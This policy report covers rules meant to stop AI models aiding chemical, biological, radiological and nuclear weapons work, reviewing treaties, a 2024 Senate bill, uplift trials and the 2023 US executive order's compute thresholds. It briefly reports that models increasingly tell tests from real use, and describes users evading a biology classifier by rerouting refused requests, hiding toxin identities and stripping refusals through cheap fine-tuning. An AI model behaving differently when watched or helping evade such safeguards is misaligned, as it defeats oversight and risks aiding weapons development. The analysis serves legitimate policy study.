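# Regulating AI to prevent assistance with chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons: scope and limits

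## The weapons, the existing bans and the case for AI rules

Since 2023, several governments have regulated, or tried to regulate, the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems out of concern that they could help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. Rules based on this concern include a 2023 US executive order, laws in California, New York and Illinois, part of the European Union's AI Act, US export controls and the limits that AI companies set for themselves. Some critics argue that rules about weapons end up regulating AI in general, while others argue that they miss the places where the danger lies.

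Most of these rules concern foundation models, which developers train on broad data and people can adapt to many tasks, from explaining chemistry to writing software. Frontier models are the most capable foundation models, and laws usually identify them by the amount of computation used in training. Some developers keep a model on their own servers and sell access to it, while others publish the trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. A developer who releases an open-weight model permanently loses the ability to restrict its use. Chaudhry and Klein (2024) stressed this irreversibility in *Chemical & Biological Weapons and Artificial Intelligence*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk.

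The rules stem from a fear of uplift, which is how much more a person can do with an AI model than with other available tools, such as web search. A model that repeats a textbook may give considerable uplift to someone who could not have found the right page, though it gives none to someone who owns the book.

### Materials and knowledge

Chemical weapons harm people through the toxic properties of a substance. Biological weapons spread disease-causing organisms or toxins, and the resulting diseases would not stop at national borders, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, an overview from the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA). Radiological weapons, such as the familiar "dirty bomb", spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, a network of research institutes, distinguishes them from chemical weapons because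 the poisoning comes from radiation. Nuclear weapons get their force from a nuclear explosion.

Regulators have to treat each of these weapons differently because the obstacles to making them differ. A nuclear weapon requires fissile material, which few states produce and which governments guard and inspect. Radioactive sources are more common because hospitals and industry use them, but they are also subject to licensing and security rules. AI advice cannot supply either material, so a government that fears a leak of nuclear knowledge can still rely on its control of the fissile material.

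That fallback is weaker for chemical and biological weapons, because many of the supplies are dual-use, meaning they have both legitimate and harmful uses. Chlorine, which armies released as a weapon in the First World War, goes into numerous commercial products. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the treaty against these weapons, warns in *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* that they could re-emerge from repurposed civilian plants, small laboratories or even homes. Where the supplies are ordinary, a lack of knowledge and skill is a larger part of what stops people. Chaudhry and Klein write that access to this expertise used to depend on a doctorate in the field, a job at a leading laboratory and the security conditions attached to sensitive research. They fear that chatbots let people bypass all of these.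 Yet they also list materials, laboratory equipment and a means of delivery among the things an attacker needs, so the contrast with nuclear weapons is one of degree. AI advice should matter most where attackers mainly lack knowledge, which points to chemistry and biology.

### What the law already forbids

The Chemical Weapons Convention already regulates dual-use chemicals by purpose, under a rule lawyers call the general purpose criterion. As OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* explains, every toxic chemical and every precursor (an ingredient for making one) counts as a chemical weapon unless someone develops, produces, stockpiles or uses it for a purpose the convention permits. The convention defines the permitted purposes but does not list the forbidden ones. A waterworks may keep chlorine to treat water, for example, but the same chlorine becomes a chemical weapon once someone intends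 to poison people with it. The type and quantity of a chemical must also fit the peaceful purpose its holder gives for it, a requirement called the principle of consistency.

The convention's lists of chemicals serve mainly to direct inspections, and the ban can apply to a chemical that is not on them. A new compound, including one that an AI system proposes, therefore falls under the ban as soon as someone makes it for use as a poison.

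The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and has almost universal membership, applies a similar test. It covers biological agents and toxins in types and quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Its members also agree not to help anyone acquire such weapons, and to take the measures needed to prevent their production at home. Unlike the chemical treaty, it has no inspectorate, but a state that suspects a breach can ask the UN Security Council to investigate.

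Nuclear law relies more on monitoring nuclear material. Under the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, states without nuclear weapons promise not to make or acquire them and not to seek or receive help in making them. They also accept safeguards, under which the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects their nuclear activities to verify that nothing is diverted from peaceful use to weapons. The Greek newspaper To Vima reported that 182 of these states had comprehensive safeguards agreements in force as of May 2023 and four did not yet. No comparable treaty bans radiological weapons.

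All three treaties bind states rather than terrorists or other non-state actors. President George W. Bush told the UN General Assembly in 2003 that the United States would seek a resolution to make proliferation by non-state actors a crime, as Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540* recounts. The UN Security Council adopted *Resolution 1540* in April 2004. The research institute Chatham House explains that because the Council had declared proliferation a threat to international peace, it could act under Chapter VII of the UN Charter and bind every state, whatever treaties that state has joined. Each state must have and enforce laws that forbid any non-state actor to make, acquire, possess or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and that forbid anyone to assist or finance the attempt. Each must also control exports of related materials, equipment and technology.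 Radioactive sources appear only in the resolution's preamble.

National statutes make these duties enforceable in criminal courts. India's *Chemical Weapons Convention Act, 2000* repeats the convention's purpose test almost word for word and applies to Indian citizens abroad and to the foreign branches of Indian companies. The United States and Britain also have criminal statutes against chemical and biological weapons.

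Under the existing bans, someone who makes a chemical weapon with a chatbot's advice commits the same crime as someone who makes it from a library book, and a person who knowingly gave the advice could be guilty too. The bans do not settle the legal position of a developer who releases a model without knowing of or intending such use. Their purpose test depends on what a particular person intends, how much of a chemical they hold and whether that amount fits the purpose. A developer deciding whether to release a model does not have these facts about its future users, and a toxicology student and a poisoner may type the same question. AI rules therefore mostly focus on capability, meaning what a model could help anybody do. This departs from the treaties that the rules draw on for authority, and much of the later dispute about the rules' scope comes from that difference.

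### Why governments choose this justification

Weapons are a politically easier basis for AI rules than disinformation, bias or lost jobs. The harm is extreme, no one campaigns for a right to make nerve agents, and the underlying conduct is already a crime almost everywhere, so a legislature need not first decide what counts as wrong. A law against AI disinformation would have to specify which statements are false and who judges them.

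Tying AI rules to existing weapons bans makes agreement easier, at home and abroad. *Double-edged tech*, a study by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, notes that the ministerial statement from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul linked the weapons capabilities of advanced AI to the chemical and biological weapons conventions and to Resolution 1540. Governments with very different views on AI had accepted those texts long before.

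Weapons of mass destruction are also a national security matter, an area where states have broad powers and existing agencies whose staff hold security clearances. A consumer regulator would need a new statute, and probably a new laboratory, to inspect an unreleased model, whereas an energy department that runs nuclear weapons laboratories already has much of the expertise.

People who want AI rules have borrowed freely from the instruments of non-proliferation law, such as export licences, checks on the final user, control lists and inspections. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) used the nuclear treaty, the chemical convention and the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export control agreement among 42 countries, as models for a worldwide system that could halt large AI training runs.

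Most existing instruments were designed for physical goods that customs officers can count, so they fit AI models poorly. The Centre for Future Generations found that the Wassenaar Arrangement covers software made specifically for weapons development but leaves out software that is "generally available to the public". On its face, this exempts open-weight models because anyone can obtain them, which is also why they worry regulators. The Centre also found it unclear whether the OPCW or an AI regulator should act first if a model turned out to be good at designing chemical weapons.

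The nuclear regime also has political problems. Its review conference in May 2026 ended in deadlock over Iran, and Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, notes that the 2015 and 2022 conferences had also broken down over a single regional issue. Six months later, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, still saw divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses. The treaty remains in force, but an AI agreement modelled on it would probably bring similar disputes as well as inspections.

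### The senators' framework of 2024

In April 2024 four members of the U.S. Senate (2024) wrote to the colleagues preparing the chamber's approach to AI and proposed a framework for four "extreme risks": biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear weapons. Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran were Republicans, Jack Reed a Democrat and Angus King an independent. They acknowledged concerns about disinformation, fraud, bias, privacy, elections and work, but left them to other legislation.

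As evidence, they chiefly cited warnings from the Defense and State Departments, the intelligence agencies, the Energy Department and the National Counterterrorism Center, along with testimony that the government might lack the authority to respond. They conceded that a dedicated person could already find much of the information online, but worried that a single tool could gather it and give it to non-experts who ask simple questions. In 2024, this kind of uplift was largely a forecast.

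The senators proposed that companies selling or renting large amounts of computing hardware for AI vet their big customers and report them. A developer would have to notify an oversight body before training a frontier model, build in safeguards against the four risks and protect the model from theft. It would also need a licence before release, with tiers based on the model's risk. A low-risk model might be released with open weights, while a riskier one might go only to vetted customers. The senators left open who should oversee these rules, but suggested the Commerce Department, the Energy Department, a new agency, or an interagency committee like the one that reviews foreign investments.

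The senators softened their proposal by limiting it to models "still yet to be developed", according to the Office of Senator Jack Reed's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, exempting those already on the market. The proposal still made little progress. The Senate working group's report largely avoided the dangers the framework addressed, according to Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024), and Romney complained that the United States had taken no regulatory action against them.

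In December the four, joined by the Democrat Maggie Hassan, turned the framework into a bill, the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024). The bill added radiological weapons to the list. Instead of requiring a licence, it would have given a new office in the Commerce Department up to 90 days to review a model and the power to prohibit its release. Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model would have faced up to ten years in prison. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from the Office of Senator Maggie Hassan, says industry would have a "presumption of approval". The bill lapsed two weeks later when that Congress ended.

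### Four choices in every rule

The short-lived bill had to define four things that any weapons-based rule must define: which models it covers, which kind of help counts, what to compare that help with, and how much harm is enough.

The senators set three conditions for a model to be covered. It had to have taken more than 10^26 operations to train, a threshold they took from the 2023 executive order. It also had to be either general-purpose or designed for work in fields such as biology, chemistry or nuclear development, and users in the United States had to have access to it. The rule is under-inclusive because the compute threshold leaves out specialised biology models trained with less computation, however dangerous their abilities. It is also over-inclusive because it covers every general-purpose model above the threshold that Americans can use, including models that don't carry the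 risk, such as one that is poor at biology.

An AI can help by giving someone a recipe, but also by explaining a paper, finding the fault in a failed experiment or designing something new. The U.S. Senate bill referred broadly to "outputs that pose" chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks, and barred the office from requiring tests for anything else. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, had already objected to that limit in its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024). It wanted the framework to cover loss of control over autonomous systems as well as misuse by people. Adding loss of control would have made the proposal much less simple, because no existing treaty or criminal code defines the offence.

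The choice of baseline is the easiest to overlook, but it may affect the outcome most. The bill defined the baseline as a person's ability to create a threat "without access to a covered frontier artificial intelligence model". It therefore includes web search, textbooks and any AI model below the compute threshold. As smaller open-weight models improve, the baseline rises and a new frontier model adds less to it. But the baseline excludes every covered model, so the tenth frontier model to reach the market would be compared with a world that had none, even if the other nine already gave the same help.

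The bill set no threshold for deaths or damage. The office could have blocked a release if it found "insufficiently mitigated" risks to national security, and it would have decided for itself what mitigation was sufficient. Later state laws set a threshold in casualties or dollars. This gives developers something definite to plan around, though nobody can say before a model's release how many people an attack it might assist would kill.

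## What trials and incidents show about AI help with weapons

Researchers measuring uplift, like legislators, must choose a baseline. They need two similar groups attempting the same task, one with an AI model and one with only web search. Many early warnings about AI and biological weapons came from demonstrations that had no comparison group. Researchers have since run several controlled trials, nearly all in biology, and the results depend heavily on whether participants worked in a laboratory or on a computer.

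### Early studies and the missing control group

In a 2023 classroom exercise, a few groups of non-scientists got chatbots to give them information relevant to dangerous biology. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* that the exercise had no control group. The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn and others raised this objection to the early claims, since a search engine might have turned up the same facts just as quickly.

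In a study published in 2024, the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack with the internet alone or with the internet and an AI model. Experts found no significant difference in how workable the plans were (p = 0.64). If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. OpenAI ran a similar trial that year with 50 experts and 50 students. It found at most a mild benefit from GPT-4, which was no longer significant after the company corrected for the number of comparisons.

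RAND's study covered models available in the summer of 2023, so it is weak evidence about later ones. In 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported that participants did 2.53 times as well with Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times as well with the weaker Sonnet 4. However, Gupta and colleagues note that Anthropic's trial had only eight to ten people in each group and that Anthropic gave the ratios without a statistical test. In groups this small, one or two unusually able participants can change the ratio substantially.

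### The laboratory trial of 2025

Someone who can write a good plan may be unable to carry it out. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested practical skill in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. (LLMs are large language models, the foundation models behind chatbots.) They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most of the team work at Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology.

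The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet, with all known AI tools blocked, including the AI summaries in search engines. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, everyone worked on five tasks that together modelled rebuilding a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory but received training only in safety and, beforehand, in using AI. The staff who assessed the results did not know which participants had used AI.

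The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%), and the difference was not statistically significant. AI did seem to help with intermediate steps. The researchers tracked 22 of these, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. On the task of growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. That difference fell just short of significance, but the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues pooled data from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

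The trial is better evidence against a very large effect than against a moderate one. On the main measure, the data were compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. So few people finished the core tasks that chance could easily have hidden a real difference.

A standard calculation shows how many participants a trial needs when success is this rare. Suppose 5% of the control group succeed and researchers want to detect a doubling to 10%. They accept a 5% risk of a false alarm, and want an 80% chance of finding the effect if it exists, which statisticians call 80% power. The number needed in each group is roughly

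n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) ÷ (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 430

The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The middle bracket measures how much the two results would vary by chance. The last term is the square of the gap the researchers hope to detect, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of people needed.

Hong and colleagues had about 76 people in each group instead of 430. They had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to succeed, a gap that about 75 people per group would have been enough to detect. At the success rates they observed, they calculated only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The lack of a significant difference therefore does not show that AI gave no uplift.

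The result still surprised specialists. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 people to predict it: 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. The median forecast was that 12% would succeed without AI and 27% with it. The virologists were furthest off, predicting 30% and 40%.

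After learning the outcome, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. They defined a major outbreak as one that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage, and they included laboratory accidents. Parry and colleagues also asked what the forecasters would think if a repeat of the trial found that 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without, and the median estimate rose to 0.7%. The forecasters evidently treated novices' laboratory skill as only one of several parts of the risk, since they thought a fivefold gain in skill would only about double it. Even so, a fraction of a percentage point matters when the harm is this large.

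### Why people did better on screen

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports a second trial, which found a much larger effect. In it, 57 novices attempted eight sets of computer-based (*in silico*) biology questions and coding problems, with or without AI. Novices with AI had 4.16 times the odds of answering correctly (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Their accuracy was just over 17%, compared with about 5% without AI, or roughly three and a half times as high. The largest gain came in a coding task, where the average score was 0.778 with AI and 0.167 without. AI made no clear difference on one set, which called for long answers about virology.

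The two results are compatible because the trials measured different things. In an on-screen test, a participant is finished once the model gives a correct answer. In the laboratory, the participant still has to recognise that the answer is correct, find the right materials and do the work by hand. Hong and colleagues found that, for the DNA assembly task, models often gave wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials. The AI group requested its first materials sooner than the internet group but was no more likely to request the right ones. Novices often cannot catch such mistakes, though an expert might have.

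Some laboratory skills are also hard to put into words, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The participants may not have made full use of the models, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for the model to examine. But more practice with chatbots might not have helped. On the cell-growing task, the only one where the researchers could compare heavier and lighter users of AI, the heavier users did no better.

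The laboratory result is closer to the harm that weapons-based rules aim to prevent, but the trial's conditions made the work easier in some ways and harder in others than it would be for a real attacker. The researchers simplified some of the work and supplied equipment and materials that an attacker would have to obtain. But an attacker could take longer than eight weeks and work with AI outside set hours. Writing for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, one of the trial's co-authors concluded that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate real-world effects.

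The on-screen result could matter more if people no longer have to do the bench work themselves. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, lists AI-powered automated laboratories among the concerns in the field. It also suggests that people with some university biology may gain more from AI help than novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. Neither of the main trials tested this, because the participants in both were novices.

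### Newer models

The models in these trials are now well over a year old. Four new frontier models came out while the laboratory trial was under way, according to METR, and companies usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and its planned release. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a four-person team more than a year. METR's post proposes running such trials about twice a year alongside quicker tests of each model, so that a company could tighten its safeguards if a trial found a problem. The post acknowledges that this works only if the company can reverse a release, which rules out open-weight models.

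Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small trial in which the AI company asked novices to plan the reconstruction of a virus, with help from either its own model, Beam, or Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Graders checked each plan for 14 things a workable plan would need. Reflection concluded that neither model offers "material bio uplift" to novices. It based this on the small number of participants and one extreme result, but those are reasons to doubt any conclusion, including a reassuring one. Reflection also compared Beam with another AI model rather than with web search, so the trial could have found little difference even if both models helped far more than a search engine. The company has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

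Forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expect slow progress on the laboratory tasks. After seeing the 2025 result, they predicted that 7% of novices with AI would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030. Many forecasts of AI progress have been too low, but this group's previous forecast was too high.

### The international assessment

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* comes closest to a shared scientific view. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote it with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. They found that advances in AI's scientific abilities had raised concern about biological weapons. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests "could not rule out" meaningful help to novices.

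Being unable to rule out the risk is a weaker finding than proof of uplift. Companies could once rule it out easily because their models did worse than experts on biology tests. METR notes that by early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model was beating 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Such tests could therefore no longer rule out the risk. Bengio and colleagues also report that pre-release testing in general has become less reliable, because models can more often distinguish tests from real use.

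Governments face what has been called an "evidence dilemma". Acting early may lock in measures that do not work, while waiting for firm evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. METR's post argues for moving early because safeguards take months to build and refine, so a company that waits for a trial to show danger will not have them ready in time. This is a reasonable argument for preparing safeguards, but it is less useful to a legislature deciding which models to restrict and how severely.

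### Five cases from Anthropic

Trials measure what people can do with AI when researchers ask them to, not whether anyone with a dangerous purpose would try. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) provides some evidence on actual use. The company was confident that its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology, but it no longer had that confidence about its current models. It described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for work that could support the development of biological weapons. It withheld the names of countries and institutions, and did not claim that the scientists meant harm.

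In the first case, Anthropic's classifier, a filter that screens conversations for dangerous biology, blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants proposed altering the chikungunya virus, which mosquitoes carry, in ways that could make it more dangerous, and planned to do the work at a military research institute. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where the company offers no service. The platform's developers rerouted refused requests to another company's model. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days.

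In the second case, a researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The classifier confined this work to Anthropic's weakest models, which the company thinks gave mainly clerical help.

The classifier did not stop the other three cases. In one, the much stronger Opus 5 took about an hour to draft an entire grant application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The stated aim was to weaken a virus by removing one of its genes. In the other two, researchers used Claude to catalogue or redesign toxins, mostly for stated medical purposes, though one researcher told Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports. Anthropic had designed the classifier to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, so the classifier let most of this toxin research through. The company concluded that no filter can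 reliably detect an expert's intent, and that it should offer its strongest biology capabilities only to vetted users.

The cases are good evidence that scientists linked to foreign states want American frontier models and will evade controls to get them. They are much weaker evidence of uplift, because nobody knows what the same scientists would have achieved without Claude. A virologist can write a grant application unaided, so the hour with Opus 5 may only have saved time. The users were trained researchers, at least some with institutional backing, so a law or company test designed around lone novices would miss them.

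The evidence of weapons work is weaker still. The physician Céline Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, quoted Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, who said it was impossible to tell whether or how the research was connected to a state weapons programme. The pathogens involved are current public health threats, so studying them is not suspicious in itself, and the US military also funds research on infectious diseases. Hiding one's location might be a sign of secret work, or equally an ambitious scientist's way of getting the best tool available. To settle the matter, Koblentz would want to see the researchers' publications, their funding and other evidence that the country has a weapons programme.

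Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who oversaw a review of biosecurity preparedness under President Obama, was more alarmed. In The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, she said the findings supported concerns that bad actors were covertly trying to use advanced AI. Koblentz's caution fits the published facts better. Anthropic said the cases did not show that Claude was about to cause a biological threat. When it searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

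The cases affected the policy debate anyway. Gonzalez (2026), in *AI fears hasten calls for regulation*, reported that the disclosure had added to calls to halt AI's advance. Gonzalez also wrote that "threat actors" had used Anthropic's models to try to develop bioweapons, a stronger claim than the company made. Gounder made the narrower point that no US law had required Anthropic to build the classifier or publish what it found, which is true whether or not any of the five scientists was working on a weapon. Without such a law, the public learns of these cases only when a company chooses to disclose them, and has to rely on the company's account.

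### Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons

Most weapons-based rules name all four kinds of weapon, but nearly all the evidence is about biological weapons. Gupta and colleagues list ten earlier studies with human participants, nine of them only or mainly about biology. The tenth, a 2024 Anthropic trial, divided 30 experts among several weapon types and found no significant uplift. All three laboratory studies on the list were about biology.

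Gupta and colleagues, who include researchers at Amazon, ran a much larger trial to fill part of this gap. They had 527 non-experts write attack plans for fictional scenarios, with roughly 130 people for each type of weapon. Some participants had only the internet, some had an unreleased AI model from the start, and some wrote a plan without the model and revised it using the model the next day. Specialists graded the plans without knowing who had used AI. The researchers counted uplift as "material" if AI raised a score by a statistically significant amount and by at least a tenth of the scale, in both new and revised plans.

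Only the radiological plans met that test. When people revised their chemical plans, AI improved practical matters such as avoiding detection, but not the science. The biological and nuclear plans showed no material improvement from AI, and the researchers considered biology the least worrying of the four. Amazon added safeguards before wider release, and in a second round of testing the model no longer exceeded the limits.

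This is nearly the opposite of what you would expect from the weapons themselves, since controls on radioactive material should limit how much advice can help. The grading may explain part of the result. Specialists scored each stage of a plan as if the earlier stages had succeeded, so the difficulty of obtaining a radioactive source did not lower the scores for later stages. Nobody carried out any part of a plan, and a plan can score higher without being easier to carry out. The result also comes from a single trial of one model. It is a reason to test radiological risks again, but it would be a weak basis for a law.

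The nuclear part of the trial is the least informative about the fear behind the rules, because participants worked on acquiring and smuggling fissile material and did not try to design a weapon. Public researchers would struggle to test weapon design, since the knowledge needed to grade the answers is largely secret. For chemical weapons, the obstacle to testing is mostly a lack of attention. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% of whom thought AI was already meaningfully raising the risk of biological weapons or would within two to three years. The experts' top concern was biology that could start a pandemic, not chemical attacks. The international report has a chapter on biological and chemical risks but none on radiological or nuclear ones. Governments may hold classified evidence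 on these weapons, but the public case for including them in AI rules rests mainly on how much harm they could do.

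## The 2023 US executive order and its compute thresholds

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023, before RAND or OpenAI had published a controlled trial of AI help with biological weapons. The order required companies to report to the government on their largest AI models, partly because those models might help someone make a weapon. President Trump revoked it within fifteen months, but later state laws reuse its threshold of 10^26 operations to determine which models they cover, and the EU's AI Act has a similar threshold of 10^25.

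### A definition based on abilities

The order defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one that is trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (predicting missing parts of the data instead of relying on human labels), has at least tens of billions of parameters, and works across a wide range of contexts (Federal Register, 2023). The model must also perform well, or be easily modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety.

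The order gave three examples of such risks. The first was "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to design, synthesise, acquire or use CBRN weapons. The others were powerful cyberattacks and the evasion of human control. The order introduced the list with "such as by", so a model could also qualify by posing some other serious risk.

The weapons example did not define how large a "substantial" effect was, or specify whether to compare the model with web search, textbooks or older AI. The word "non-experts" also excluded help for trained scientists, such as the researchers in the five cases Anthropic later described.

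The definition depended on what a model was able to do, so a model met it even if its developer had added safeguards. Paul Scharre explained why in an annotated copy of the order from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank (CNAS (2023)). Training a foundation model can cost tens of millions of dollars, but a few hundred dollars of further training can be enough to change it, including by removing its refusals.

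This made the definition hard to use in advance, because a company still planning a model cannot know whether it will be good at helping novices with weapons. The order therefore based the reporting duties on the amount of computation used in training, which the company could know.

### What companies had to report

The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to impose the reporting duties under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information from industry for national defence. Companies developing these models, or intending to, had to report their training plans, who held the model's weights, how they protected the training process and the weights from theft or tampering, and how the model had done in safety tests. Until the government issued guidance on testing, they had to include the results of any tests they had run on whether the model could help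 with biological weapons. The interim list of tests did not mention chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, and a company that had not tested for help with biological weapons had no such results to report.

These duties did not give the government power to block a release, and companies did not need a licence. The order also commissioned studies, including one from the Department of Homeland Security on CBRN misuse and one from the National Academies on AI and biosecurity.

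Until Commerce wrote its own technical conditions, the duties applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them.

Commerce sent companies a mandatory survey in January 2024 and proposed a permanent rule that September. Under the proposal in the Federal Register (2024), a company would notify the department every quarter of any training run planned for the next six months that would exceed 10^26 operations, then answer detailed questions within 30 days. Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that complying would take them about 5,000 hours a year in total. The proposal left biological models to a separate survey.

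The proposal's legal justification was far from the public one. Because the Defense Production Act concerns industrial supply, Commerce mostly argued that military manufacturers would need AI models that were available, reliable and secure. Its last argument was the danger that hostile states or terrorists would use the models to develop weapons.

Commerce had not finalised the rule when Trump revoked the Biden order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. The order was one of 78 actions listed in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which criticised diversity programmes, open borders, "climate extremism" and overregulation but gave no reason specific to AI. In a further order, printed in the Federal Register (2025), Trump told officials to review everything agencies had done under the Biden order and to write a new action plan. The plan,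 published in July 2025, emphasised deregulation but also covered misuse by malicious actors, according to the law firm Paul Hastings' *White House Releases AI Action Plan*.

A president can revoke an executive order without a vote in Congress, so the reporting duties ended without anyone having to show that the danger had fallen. A June 2026 order covers some of the same tasks, but the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes that order's oversight as voluntary.

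### Counting operations

A developer can estimate the computation for a planned model with a short formula:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a small unit of data, such as part of a word or one letter of a DNA sequence. For each token, the model performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or two operations. Calculating how to adjust the parameters then takes roughly four more operations per parameter. Commerce's proposed rule also counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations.

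Take a general model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, about the dimensions of the largest Llama 3.1 model, which Meta released with open weights in 2024:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

That is a little over a third of the general threshold, so the developer would not have had to report anything. A model with a trillion parameters would cross the threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens.

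Now take a biological sequence model with 40 billion parameters and 9 trillion tokens, close to the dimensions of Evo 2, a DNA model from the Arc Institute:

6 × (4 × 10^10) × (9 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24

This is about 22 times the biological threshold but only about 2% of the general one. Without the lower threshold, a rule based on computation would have missed one of the largest biology models.

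The order's threshold for computing clusters fits the same scheme. It applied to clusters with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second, enough to perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or less than twelve days. Real clusters run well below their theoretical maximum, so a training run of that size would take longer.

### Biological design tools

Evo 2 is a biological design tool, a specialised model trained on data such as protein or DNA sequences. Some of these tools predict a protein's shape, some propose new proteins or drug molecules, and others estimate how a mutation would change a virus. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, notes that the same models could speed up work on drugs and vaccines or help someone develop a new pathogen.

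Biological AI tools pose a different danger from chatbots. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* argues that some of these tools could extend what science can do and make deadlier attacks possible, rather than lower the skill an attacker needs. If so, they would mainly help experts, whom the order's weapons example left out.

These biological tools fail to meet almost every criterion in a rule written for large general models. They are trained on narrow data and do a narrow range of tasks. Most have between tens of millions and a few billion parameters, according to Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a 2026 survey of 1,196 models by a research group that tracks AI trends. The largest training runs in biology used about 10^24 operations, roughly a hundredth of what a frontier model takes. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response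 to NTIA RFC on Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* noted in March 2024 that even Evo, the broad and capable predecessor of Evo 2, fell below the order's size requirement because it had only 7 billion parameters.

The lower threshold was meant to close this gap, but it left others. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* (2024) found one model above 10^23 operations, xTrimoPGLM. This protein model has 100 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens, which by the formula takes 6 × 10^23 operations. Two Chinese organisations, the company BioMap and Tsinghua University, developed it, and Commerce's proposed rule covered only people and organisations in the United States or under its laws. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *xTrimoPGLM*, also made the model's weights public, so Americans could use a model that no American company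 had to report.

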